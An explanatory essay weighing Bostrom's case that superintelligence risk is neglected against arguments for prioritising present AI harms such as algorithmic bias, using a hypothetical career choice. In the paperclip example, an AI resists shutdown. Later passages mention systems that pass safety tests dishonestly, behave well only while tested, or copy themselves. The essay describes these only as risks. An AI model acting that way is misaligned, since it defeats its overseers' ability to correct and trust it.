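# Superintelligence risk against near-term problems: the argument that too few people work on it

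## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. The definition comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He and others argue that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, that very few people work on preventing this, and that extra effort there does an unusual amount of good. Some critics answer that the same effort could relieve harms people already suffer. Others think the danger is too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet. The dispute is largely about how to divide a limited supply of able people and money.

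Suppose a mathematician has four job offers. A trading firm would pay her the most. A university laboratory wants her to design tests that detect bias in hiring software, the programs companies use to sort job applications. A malaria charity needs someone to work out from patchy data which districts should get medicine first. The fourth offer is in safety research, which here means technical or governance work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In which job would she do the most good?

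Suppose she would be equally good at all four. That is a large assumption, since the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. But the assumption isolates the part of her choice that a foundation or a government also faces. The remaining question is how much difference she would make by working on one problem rather than another. This is narrower than asking which problem is worst, because she cannot solve any of them alone.

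### Superintelligence and existential risk

In *FAQ*, a text posted online well before his book, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as something that does far better than the most able people in nearly every field, including social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls far short of that. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it runs on (a digital computer, a network of computers, or a human brain with extra circuitry), though almost everyone who uses the word today means a machine.

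An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might die out. It might survive but stagnate permanently, never coming near the limits of what technology could do for it. It might come near those limits, but in a form so flawed that it can't be repaired. Or it might come near them in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. The world wars and the Spanish flu were not existential catastrophes by this definition, because later generations recovered.

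The concept of existential catastrophe is less precise than the definition suggests. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.) The two definitions can classify the same event differently. If a collapse left the survivors one chance in a thousand of ever rebuilding, their potential would in one sense be intact, since they could still recover, but nearly all of the expected value would be lost.

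The usual explanation of why a superintelligent machine might harm people involves no malice. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and a reason to use the atoms in human bodies to make more. Both reasons follow from the goal, and neither requires the agent to value survival for its own sake. A machine with the same goal but little ability would do little harm. The danger comes from combining a goal that leaves out what people care about with enough ability to achieve it. Bostrom thinks most possible final goals would have similar results, a much stronger claim than the example alone can support. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a sceptic, argues that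 superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves.

The alignment problem is how to make a very capable AI pursue what its makers intend. Bostrom's earlier texts call it the control problem. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom says the challenge is to find a final goal that would truly benefit humanity and then to build the first superintelligence so that it has that goal. Only the second part is alignment as defined above. An AI could be aligned with makers who intend something dreadful, which is one reason safety research includes governance as well as engineering.

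### Two meanings of "near-term problems"

Near-term problems are harms that people suffer now, and the phrase covers two quite different groups of them.

Some near-term problems come from today's AI. The usual examples, according to Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), are data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons. The mathematician's offer from the bias laboratory falls in this group. Other near-term problems, such as poverty, malaria and parasitic worms, have little or nothing to do with AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the worms have infected a billion people with neglected tropical diseases.

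Arguments about one group of near-term problems mostly don't settle questions about the other, though they are often used as if they did. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2016 newspaper article in which the AI scholar Kate Crawford calls talk of existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her complaint is about crowding out, the loss of attention or money for one problem because another gains it. Crowding out is plausible, or at least testable, where the two concerns share an audience, such as journalists or the legislators drafting an AI bill. Whether malaria charities lose anything is a separate question, and answering it would require looking at donors.

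80,000 Hours gives an estimate of around $3,000 per life saved for today's cheapest life-saving programmes, such as antimalarial medicines. Someone might cite that figure against funding safety research, where nobody can point to a life saved, but the same objection applies to a laboratory that studies hiring software. A person who wants to fund the laboratory and not the safety researchers needs some further reason, perhaps about justice or the quality of the evidence. One can also argue that methods for finding faults in today's AI will help with later, more capable systems. That might be a good reason to see bias work and safety research as complementary, but it doesn't show how either compares with malaria programmes.

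Prunkl and Whittlestone find that people who describe AI problems as "near-term" or "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A near-term problem can have long-term effects. Hiring software is present technology, but if it shuts a group out of good jobs, the resulting inequality could last for generations and might be very hard to undo. People also work on present harms for different reasons. Some think we owe more to people alive today, some think advanced AI is too far off or too hard to predict, and some think today's problems are as grave as anything to come.

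### What one more person adds

Suppose ten people work on a problem and together prevent 100 deaths a year, an average of ten each. An eleventh joins and the total rises to 102, so her marginal value is two deaths prevented a year. Marginal value is the good done by one more person or one more dollar, and it should guide her choice of job, rather than the average.

The gap can be bigger than this in real life. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, a former British doctor first estimates the average. He credits medical care with about 6.25 extra years of healthy life per person and divides the total among roughly three doctors per thousand people, which gives about 2,100 healthy years per doctor. If thirty such years count as one life saved, the average doctor saves about 70 lives in a career.

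He then estimates how much good one extra doctor does. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he plots each country's burden of disease against its number of doctors. The curve falls steeply up to about 50 doctors per 100,000 people and is nearly flat after that. Britain has 300. On his fitted line, adding one more reduces the yearly loss from 26,678 healthy years per 100,000 people to 26,673. Five healthy years saved annually over a forty-year career comes to about seven lives. He thinks even this is too high, because richer countries have more doctors and are also healthier for other reasons, nurses and laboratory staff deserve part of the credit, and a student who turns down a place at medical school leaves it for the next applicant. His final guess is one or two lives. All these numbers are uncertain, and the link between doctors and health is no longer statistically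 significant once he controls for wealth and other factors. But the drop from 70 is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

The drop occurs because, when a doctor leaves, the remaining colleagues take over the most important part of the work and leave the least important part undone. The British figures cannot show whether one more person achieves more where there are few colleagues, as in safety research.

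The mathematician must also count her opportunity cost, which is the value of what a person or a sum of money would otherwise have done. Her trading job has some value because she could give part of the salary away. The same doctor estimates that he saved about a tenth of a life in his first year on the wards. He also gave away around £10,000 that year, and he reckons that the half that went to global health charities saved about 1.6 lives, at the somewhat higher price of $5,000 each. If the mathematician would keep all her salary, the opportunity cost of leaving the trading firm is much lower, and it is lower still if the firm can replace her with someone nearly as able.

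### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare whole problems rather than jobs usually consider three factors. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, typically a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and resources the problem receives relative to its size. Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection* notes that 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

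Neglectedness alone is weak evidence that more people should work on a problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health but which only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent at its source. Many scientists avoid the field because they believe the problem is very hard, and if they are right, its neglect is not a reason to enter it. Neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, such as not caring about the people affected. How promising a cause looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. "Malaria" will look like a better cause than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health, and a motivated advocate could make AI look better in the same way by carefully choosing which part of it to assess.

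How important a problem is depends partly on one's values. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. For anyone who holds it, an existential risk outweighs almost everything else of similar probability. Effective Altruism Concepts' *existential risks* reports the objection that we have a special responsibility to people alive now that we do not have to people not yet born. Superintelligence is still important if we accept this objection, but the advice may change. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only existing people and likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, on this basis, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

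### Important and urgent

A problem is important if a lot is at stake, and urgent if delay would make the outcome worse. For example, a coastal town might learn that the sea will reach its lowest streets in about forty years, or possibly in twenty-five. Engineers need fifteen years of tide records to design a sea wall, and building it takes another ten. Construction does not need to start this decade, but the town has to install tide gauges this year to be ready for the earlier date. The flood is therefore an important problem, but the only urgent work is installing the gauges, which are cheap.

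Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In 2014, Bostrom answered the question of when a machine would become superintelligent with "Nobody knows", and added that one should spread probability over a wide range of dates and not plan around a single year. How early to start work on the risk then depends on how long the preparation takes, and on the earliest dates in the range as well as the middle ones.

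The last chapter of his book applies a similar idea to research. *Superintelligence 29*, a post from an online reading group, summarises the idea as follows. A discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, the earlier date hardly matters, and later thinkers or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them. But an answer about AI safety is of little use if it arrives after the superintelligent machine does.

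People who miss the distinction between urgency and importance can misunderstand each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example from 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon as evidence against the existential threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about the risk's urgency to dispute its importance. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today.

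The mathematician will hear three kinds of advice. Bostrom and those who agree with him would put more people and money into safety research now, because so much is at stake and so few people work on it. Others would put present harms first, because people are already suffering from them and we understand better how to help. A third group would wait. It includes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who, according to *Superintelligence 29*, thinks the danger is so far away that he does not know how to work on it productively.

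## Bostrom's argument that too few people work on superintelligence risk

Bostrom made his case for putting more people into safety research in pieces, mostly in interviews and short essays between 2014 and 2018. Put in order, the pieces are:

1. If superintelligence goes wrong, humanity could lose its whole future.
2. The probability of this is not negligible.
3. Work done before superintelligence exists can improve the odds.
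4. Almost nobody does this work.
5. The people and money it needs are tiny beside what goes to less important ends.
6. Therefore, extra effort on the problem is well spent.

Bostrom's conclusion is about the marginal value of extra people and money. In a 2015 interview with The Register, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*, he said that more research on the control problem looked like what could help most. He said more world peace would help too, but he found it hard to see how "three extra people or an extra million dollars" would make a material difference to it. He wasn't ranking peace below AI safety, so someone who thinks war is the greater evil could still agree with him about where to send the million dollars.

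He was also unsure about other broad improvements. He said economic growth tends to make societies more decent, but it might also bring more investment in AI and leave less time to prepare, so it could raise or lower the risk.

### The stakes and the probability

In Thornhill's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), Bostrom told the *Financial Times* that earthquakes, wars and plagues have all happened before, but "we have never, so far, permanently destroyed the entire future". He argued that preventing such a catastrophe would benefit far more people than solving cancer or extreme poverty, particularly if civilisation later spreads to other stars. His argument relies on longtermism, since nearly all of those people do not exist yet. Someone who counts only the living can accept a smaller version, because human extinction would still kill about eight billion people. But that version gives AI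 risk a much smaller advantage over malaria and cancer as a priority.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put millions into research on the control problem, ranks AI above other existential risks. In an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, from which Bostrom's institute grew, he calls AI a "meta-risk" because getting it right would help with the other risks, but dealing with them would not make AI safe.

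Bostrom also counts the possible gains among the stakes. He told Thornhill that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence, and he has not usually argued that people should stop building AI. In an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press (2014), he called the question of stopping "somewhat idle" because the incentives are strong and the advances come from large numbers of people all over the world, working in many fields, including neuroscience, statistics, hardware design and robotics. If nobody is going to stop the work, the remaining option is to prepare for its success.

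Bostrom offers little argument in the interviews for any particular probability of disaster. His reasons for taking the danger seriously are in his book, and critics have disputed them. Goertzel (2015), the chairman of a technology company, argues in his essay *Superintelligence* that the dangers are smaller than Bostrom claims. An Oxford colleague who did not want to be named told Thornhill that runaway superintelligence would not make his list of the ten worst existential threats. Bostrom answered such doubts by saying that his advice did not depend on a precise number. Whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent, he told Thornhill, it would still make sense to do "some of the things I think should be done". This strong claim depends on how small the field is.

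### Whether early work can change the odds

According to Bostrom, critics of the book fell into two camps. Some thought the control problem would be easy or would never arise. Others thought controlling a superintelligence was impossible, so there was no point in trying. Both camps could conclude that nobody needed to do anything now. Bostrom defended a third possibility, that the problem is hard but solvable if people start early enough and bring enough mathematical talent to it.

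Extra research does most of its good in this third case. If the problem is easy, the engineers who build the machine will probably solve it along the way, and if it is impossible, more researchers won't help, except perhaps by finding this out in time. In the Oxford Martin School article, Bostrom admits that we will not know how difficult the problem is until we have solved it. So the value of extra research depends on how likely one thinks the third case is. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy and a 40% chance that it is impossible has 10% left for the third case, and should value the research at roughly a tenth of what it would be worth if that case were certain.

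Bostrom makes a modest claim about how much effort can achieve. In *A Difficult Topic*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that the probability of a good outcome depends mainly on how hard the problem is, and that how well people organise themselves will have "some effect on the odds". He did not estimate the size of the effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so in 2015.

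The same essay argues for starting early both to make progress on the problem and to recruit very able people, so that they are already in place when the nature of the challenge becomes clearer. Recruiting early could still be worthwhile if most of the research of the 2010s turned out to be useless, because the researchers would still be there and would know the subject better than newcomers. It could also fail if the early recruits got attached to the wrong approach and taught it to everyone who came later.

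*A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests that funders might do better to pick capable people than promising projects, for example by supporting someone for two years and then looking at what they have done. Bostrom thought the best approach might be one nobody had thought of yet, so he wanted the field to try many at once. In the Register interview he added that people who enter early shape the field's culture, and he hoped they would care about humanity's long-term future as well as being clever. If he was right, the tenth researcher might matter more than the thousandth because of this influence on culture, regardless of which problems are still unsolved.

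The last chapter of *Superintelligence* gives a more general test for choosing what to work on. According to *Superintelligence 29*'s summary, the work should be time-sensitive, robustly good (good in many scenarios and on many moral views) and elastic to effort (a little more input produces a lot more output). Bostrom thought that strategic analysis and capacity building did well on these criteria. Strategic analysis includes searching for considerations that could reverse our view of whether an intervention helps or harms. Capacity building means assembling able people and well-informed donors who can respond when such considerations turn up. He listed technical safety research among other things that might be cost-effective. In the interviews of the following year, he put research on the control problem first.

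Readers in the online group objected to the robustness criterion. They asked why anyone should prefer a project just because it does reasonably well under many assumptions, when another has higher expected value. One reader suggested a good answer, which is that insisting on robustness partly corrects for people's tendency to overestimate the benefits of their own projects and underestimate the harms. The reader pointed out that Bostrom had not made that case.

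Safety research might fail the robustness test by drawing talented people towards AI in general, which could bring superintelligence sooner. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Bostrom considered a case in which 100 talented people join AI safety and another 100 join AI development. He thought the net effect on existential risk would be substantially beneficial, even if faster AI development is bad in itself, because the safety field was much smaller than the development field.

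Years later, Bostrom recalled that about 10,000 people had been building AI and about five had been thinking about how to control it. With those figures, adding a hundred people to each group would enlarge development by 1 per cent and make the safety field 21 times as big. For the net effect to be bad, the extra developers would have to do more harm than the extra safety researchers did good. That is possible if safety research achieves nothing, but not very plausible otherwise. The argument gets weaker as the safety field grows. With 1,000 safety researchers, a hundred more would add only 10 per cent. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate, but a method for making AI do what people want may also make it easier to sell.

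### How few people there were

Asked in 2014 how many people were working on the control problem, Bostrom said it was hard to estimate but "probably about six". The Oxford Martin School article that quotes him also mentions four institutes that study existential risks, so he must have been counting narrowly, presumably only people who spent most of their time on how to control a superintelligent machine. The figure is a guess made in conversation, but the argument would change little if the true number were sixty, which would still have been very few.

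The reason so few people worked on superintelligence risk is more informative than the number who did. Bostrom said that many academics had kept away because the subject attracted "crackpots or crazies". Neglect is discouraging when experts think a problem is too hard, as with ageing. But fear of looking foolish comes from concern about academic careers and is very weak evidence of whether the problem is soluble, so an able person who didn't mind the embarrassment might have found easy discoveries that nobody had tried to make. Embarrassment can't have been the only reason, since some researchers stayed away because they thought superintelligence was centuries off or that there was nothing useful to do yet.

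Bostrom made a related point in his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority by counting academic publications. Far more papers dealt with dung beetles, or with snowboarding, than with human extinction. This comparison is weaker evidence than the headcount. It covers extinction from any cause, so it doesn't isolate AI, and a keyword search misses relevant work that uses other terms, as a study of the climate after a nuclear war may do. The count also doesn't show what one more paper would achieve.

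Bostrom made the broadest version of this complaint in Martin Ford's *Nick Bostrom* (2018), a book chapter in the form of an interview. He asked Ford to imagine that humanity has a supply of chips representing concern to place on different threats, and he thought we placed them badly. He said that at any time in the last century there was perhaps one big worry that educated people were supposed to have. A hundred years ago it was the supposed genetic decline of the population, then it was nuclear war, then overpopulation, and by 2018 it was global warming, with AI "creeping up".

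Ford asked whether climate change was on the list of existential threats at Bostrom's institute. "Not so much," Bostrom replied, because a lot of people were already working on it and he could not see how a few degrees of warming would cause extinction or permanently destroy the future. These reasons are independent, and only the first is about neglect. Someone who thinks extreme warming could end civilisation should reject the second reason, but might still accept that one more person working on climate change would add little. Accepting only the second reason means disagreeing with climate campaigners about the size of the problem, and counting the people who work on it can't settle that disagreement.

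The picture of the chips also treats concern and working time as the same resource. A newspaper reader can easily worry about both climate change and AI in one afternoon, but a mathematician can hold only one full-time job. Moving concern from one problem to another is useful to the extent that it also moves jobs and grants.

Bostrom applied similar reasoning within AI research. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, he expected that research with near-term relevance would probably get funding anyway, while stranger problems that nobody has to face until a machine reaches human level were more likely to go unfunded. He thought that philanthropists should put more of their money into these stranger problems, even if the problems were unlikely ever to arise, because far-sighted giving was most likely to make a difference there.

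This point about what would happen without the donor is a good one for some near-term problems. A company that sells speech recognition will pay to make it more reliable, so a donor who funds the same research may only be saving the company money. But the point doesn't apply to near-term problems in general. Nobody sells malaria medicine at a profit to families who can't pay for it, and a company whose hiring software is biased may have little reason to look for the bias. The case for funding alignment research could also change. If AI companies find that they need this research to make their products work, they will pay for it, and a donor who follows Bostrom's reasoning should then fund whatever the companies still leave out.

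### How little it would cost

The fifth premise is often stated as a comparison with consumer technology and finance. Many people with strong mathematical training spend their careers getting users to click on advertisements or pricing securities slightly faster than a competitor. If a tiny fraction of them moved to safety research, that field would become several times larger and the industries they left would barely be affected.

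Bostrom makes a similar point about academic talent in his book. He quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, indicates that the winner could have accomplished something important but didn't. The remark is a joke and unfair to mathematics, but it fits Bostrom's view that many theorems could wait a few decades without much loss.

The comparison works because safety research needed the same people. Bostrom told the Register that the field needed highly talented people with backgrounds in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and maybe some in philosophy, who would work closely with AI practitioners. Thornhill reported in 2016 that a post-doctoral AI specialist in Silicon Valley earned about $400,000 a year. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research on AI safety, which Bostrom called "extremely welcome". At Silicon Valley salaries,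 it would have paid for 25 specialists for one year, enough to transform a field of half a dozen people but only a small hiring round for Google or Facebook.

But even if moving people out of other work loses little in total, the loss per person could still be large. The fact that finance employs many clever people doesn't prove that one more would achieve nothing there. It makes this more likely, provided that the best people aren't also the ones who matter most in their current jobs. The premise is more plausible for money, since a rich donor's last million usually does the donor very little good.

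### Which premises carry the conclusion

Bostrom's argument depends most on the premise that early work can change the odds. If it can't, the size of the stakes is irrelevant, and it makes sense that few people are trying. Bostrom also had the least direct evidence for this premise. He could point to questions that looked open and to people who might answer them, but in 2015 there was no superintelligence, or anything close to one, on which to test the answers.

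The claim about 1 per cent and 80 per cent needs more care. Suppose the good that one more researcher does is the product of three numbers: the probability of catastrophe without her, the value of what would be lost, and the share of the risk that her work removes. If the probability falls from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, the product falls by a factor of 80. Safety research is then still better than her next best job only if it was more than 80 times as good when the probability was 80 per cent.

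Joining might have been the better choice when the field had six people. For illustration, we can assume that each doubling of the field removes an equal share of the risk, so one more person in a field 100 times as large removes about a hundredth as much. We can also assume that with six people in the field and the risk at 80 per cent, joining does 200 times as much good as taking the job at the malaria charity.

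| People in the field | Good done relative to the malaria job, risk at 80% | Good done relative to the malaria job, risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 times | 2.5 times |
| 600 | 2 times | one fortieth |

With six people working on the risk, the optimist and the pessimist should give the mathematician the same advice, as Bostrom said, but with 600 they should give her opposite advice. Her decision then depends on the argument about probability that he had set aside. The starting figure of 200 is invented, and with a higher one it would take more people before the advice differed. But it would differ eventually, as long as each extra person removes less of the risk than the one before and the stakes are finite.

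A longtermist might reply that 200 is far too low. Going from 200 times to one fortieth is a fall by a factor of 8,000, but if the future could contain trillions of lives, even an eight-thousandth of the right starting figure could be worth more than any other job. That may be so, but then the stakes alone decide the comparison with malaria. The shortage of researchers doesn't affect it, and the result would be the same if a million people worked on AI safety. For a longtermist, neglect matters mainly when choosing among existential risks. Engineered pandemics and superintelligence threaten the same future, so the stakes are roughly equal, and the choice depends on how likely each risk is and how much one more person can do about it.

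The argument also doesn't establish how far the field should grow. If its premises are true, it shows that the field was too small when it had about six people. But it concerns only the next few researchers, and the value of adding a seventh is little guide to the value of adding a seven-hundredth. To set a target, Bostrom would have needed to know how quickly the returns fall and what the recruits would otherwise have done. He told Ford in 2018 that more resources would be beneficial, which is compatible with a field of 500 or 50,000. A member of the online reading group had already noticed this gap in 2015. He suspected that safety research might hit diminishing returns quickly, since human-level AI still seemed some way off. He didn't think funding was too high yet, but he recommended tracking what each new researcher added.

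### From too little concern to fear of too much

As the subject became famous, Bostrom stopped asking for more alarm. He told Thornhill in 2016 that the world needed to get on with the hard work rather than ring the bell and scream. In Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, another interview about the book, he said that he had achieved one of his aims, which was to draw attention to the risk. The task now was to channel that attention and recruit "some really bright researchers". He also worried that if the people building AI felt portrayed as villains, they might band together and deny that there was any danger.

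He said much the same to Ford in 2018, describing safety research as growing fast but still very small in absolute terms. So by then he thought the shortage of concern had eased but the shortage of researchers had not. He gave the earlier alarm some credit, since he wasn't sure the field would have attracted as much talent without it. He also thought it was too early for governments to get involved, because nobody could yet say what they should do. When Ford asked about Musk's claim that superintelligence was a bigger threat than North Korea, Bostrom said such talk could make things worse if it led to an arms race in which nobody listened to calls for caution.

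By 2023 he had begun to worry about too much fear. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary posted that year, quotes from his interview with the online magazine UnHerd. He said that people had neglected the control problem for decades but that this had changed, so there was less need to add to the "concern bucket". He thought it unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, that fear would grow until the world in effect banned advanced AI permanently. He thought this would be tragic because he believes every path to a really great future runs through superintelligence. Humanity might also go extinct in the meantime from something else, such as synthetic biology.

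The interview was much less than a recantation, though some people who dismissed the risk from AI shared it as one. Bostrom said yes when asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, but he also said that the best level of concern was slightly higher than the current one, and that AI was more dangerous than most people realised. He feared that concern would pass the right level and keep rising. The commentary also quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, who agreed that overreaction was possible but thought underreaction far more likely and more harmful. They seem to disagree partly about how easy it would be to stop AI development, and someone who thinks a permanent ban is nearly impossible has little reason to fear causing one by accident.

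His 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, the one that compares it to risky surgery, goes further in this direction. Bostrom begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

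$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 per cent. Most of this startling result comes from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of one third. And a gamble can raise average life expectancy without being one that a sensible person would take, which is why later parts of the paper allow for people who value each additional year less than the one before.

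The paper then adds the option of waiting. Delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people go on dying, about 170,000 a day. A short wait is enough if safety research moves very fast. If it barely moves, waiting achieves little, so it is usually better to launch while more people alive today can still benefit. The longest delays are optimal when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. For many settings of the model, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

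This is all consistent with the case for more safety researchers. In the model, the only reason to wait is that somebody is making the system safer, and faster safety work makes a launch on any given date less dangerous. A brief pause would also be of little use without trained people ready to start work, which was one of his reasons in 2015 for recruiting early. However, he has changed his assessment of how much harm delay does. Waiting a decade does almost no harm if the aim is to protect a future that might last for millions of years, but it means the loss of hundreds of millions of lives if only existing people count.

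The mathematician Olle Häggström, who once wrote that *Superintelligence* might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, was appalled by the new paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom has said in reply to comments that he would not defend the paper's moral standpoint as the correct one, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated view. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had left out the other part, an analysis of timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, because of length and might never write it. The paper therefore doesn't give his overall judgement about when to build superintelligence, and Häggström has some reason to worry that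 people will quote it as if it did.

In the August 2026 version of his website, Bostrom describes the arrival of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". Beside the entry for his 2014 book, he complains that we could have spent the years since then preparing, but spent most of them on the couch eating potato chips. He adds that there is now some sense of alarm, but that it is unclear whether we can get into shape in time.

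## The case for putting present harms first, and whether they lose attention

Many people who put present harms first work in or near AI ethics, the field that studies bias, surveillance, misinformation and other effects of AI systems already in use. They often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to test that claim.

### Harms that already have victims

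Hospitals in the United States used a commercial program to decide which patients should get extra care. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues showed that the program missed many Black patients who needed that care. It used the predicted cost of treating each patient as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

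Researchers didn't need a theory of future machines to see what went wrong in the hospital case. They could find the patients, explain the error, change the formula and count the referrals again. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, cites the case among several documented harms to Black people. It also points to harm from measures that developers introduced to make AI safer. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make language models behave well, hurt racialised users, especially speakers of African American English.

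Measurable results are an advantage, because people can tell when something isn't working and stop doing it. But being easier to measure doesn't make a harm larger, and choosing work by that standard would favour malaria charities over most work on AI bias. A better reason for putting these victims first is that somebody is responsible for what happened to them. If a company sells a program that denies sick people care, it owes them a remedy, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. But this duty falls mainly on the company, the hospitals and the regulators. The mathematician with four job offers has harmed nobody, so the duty gives her much less reason to choose the laboratory that studies hiring software.

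Silva and Oduro's main argument is about power. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. In their view, dangers that would reach him count as catastrophes, while harms that Black people already suffer count as bias. As evidence, they cite the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would oblige a company to add safeguards or hold a model back. The frameworks cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread, although Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

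*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It repeats the charge that wealthy people who stress existential risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is misinformation that did damage in Kenya before large language models existed.

Someone who worries about extinction can answer that the distinction does follow severity, since extinction would also kill everyone who suffers from discrimination. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, made a similar argument when an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it compares a harm that is happening with one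 that may never happen, so the comparison also depends on how likely extinction is. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that, for those who believe in it, the prospect of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". If that held however unlikely extinction was, every imaginable route to extinction would outrank every actual injustice, and few people would accept that.

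People can rank extinction as the greater threat and still take present harms seriously. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing us is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. They leave out the end of the sentence, where Hinton says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the whole sentence and complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the safety movement, made the same cut.

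### Whether work on present harms would be enough

Work on present harms may also be good preparation for later ones. An essay in TIME recommends that independent auditors examine how AI laboratories develop their systems. Audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and the essay suggests that they could later catch an AI system that subverts human control or copies itself. A country that already has trained auditors with a legal right to enter the laboratories will be better prepared to catch such systems.

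Some of the auditors' knowledge would not carry over. An auditor finds bias in facial recognition by comparing error rates between groups of people. A system that behaves well only while someone is testing it could pass many such comparisons. Auditors would still need the right of access, but someone would also have to invent new methods for them to use.

Some critics go further and argue that dealing with today's problems would also deal with most of the extreme danger. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors imagine AI in a system for launching nuclear weapons. It could kill millions through unexpected behaviour, and they think a flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call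 the general line of thought the argument from human frailty. Slightly simplified, their version is:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only through human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
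6. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

Premise 5 is the weakest. Suppose the failing that matters is that managers trust a safety test that a clever system has learned to pass dishonestly. Correcting this requires knowing that systems can learn to do it and how to detect it, which means studying the scenarios that the conclusion sets aside. The argument also includes no reason why people shouldn't work on both. Its supporters would need to show that the downsides of doing both are too great, and as Swoboda and colleagues point out, they haven't.

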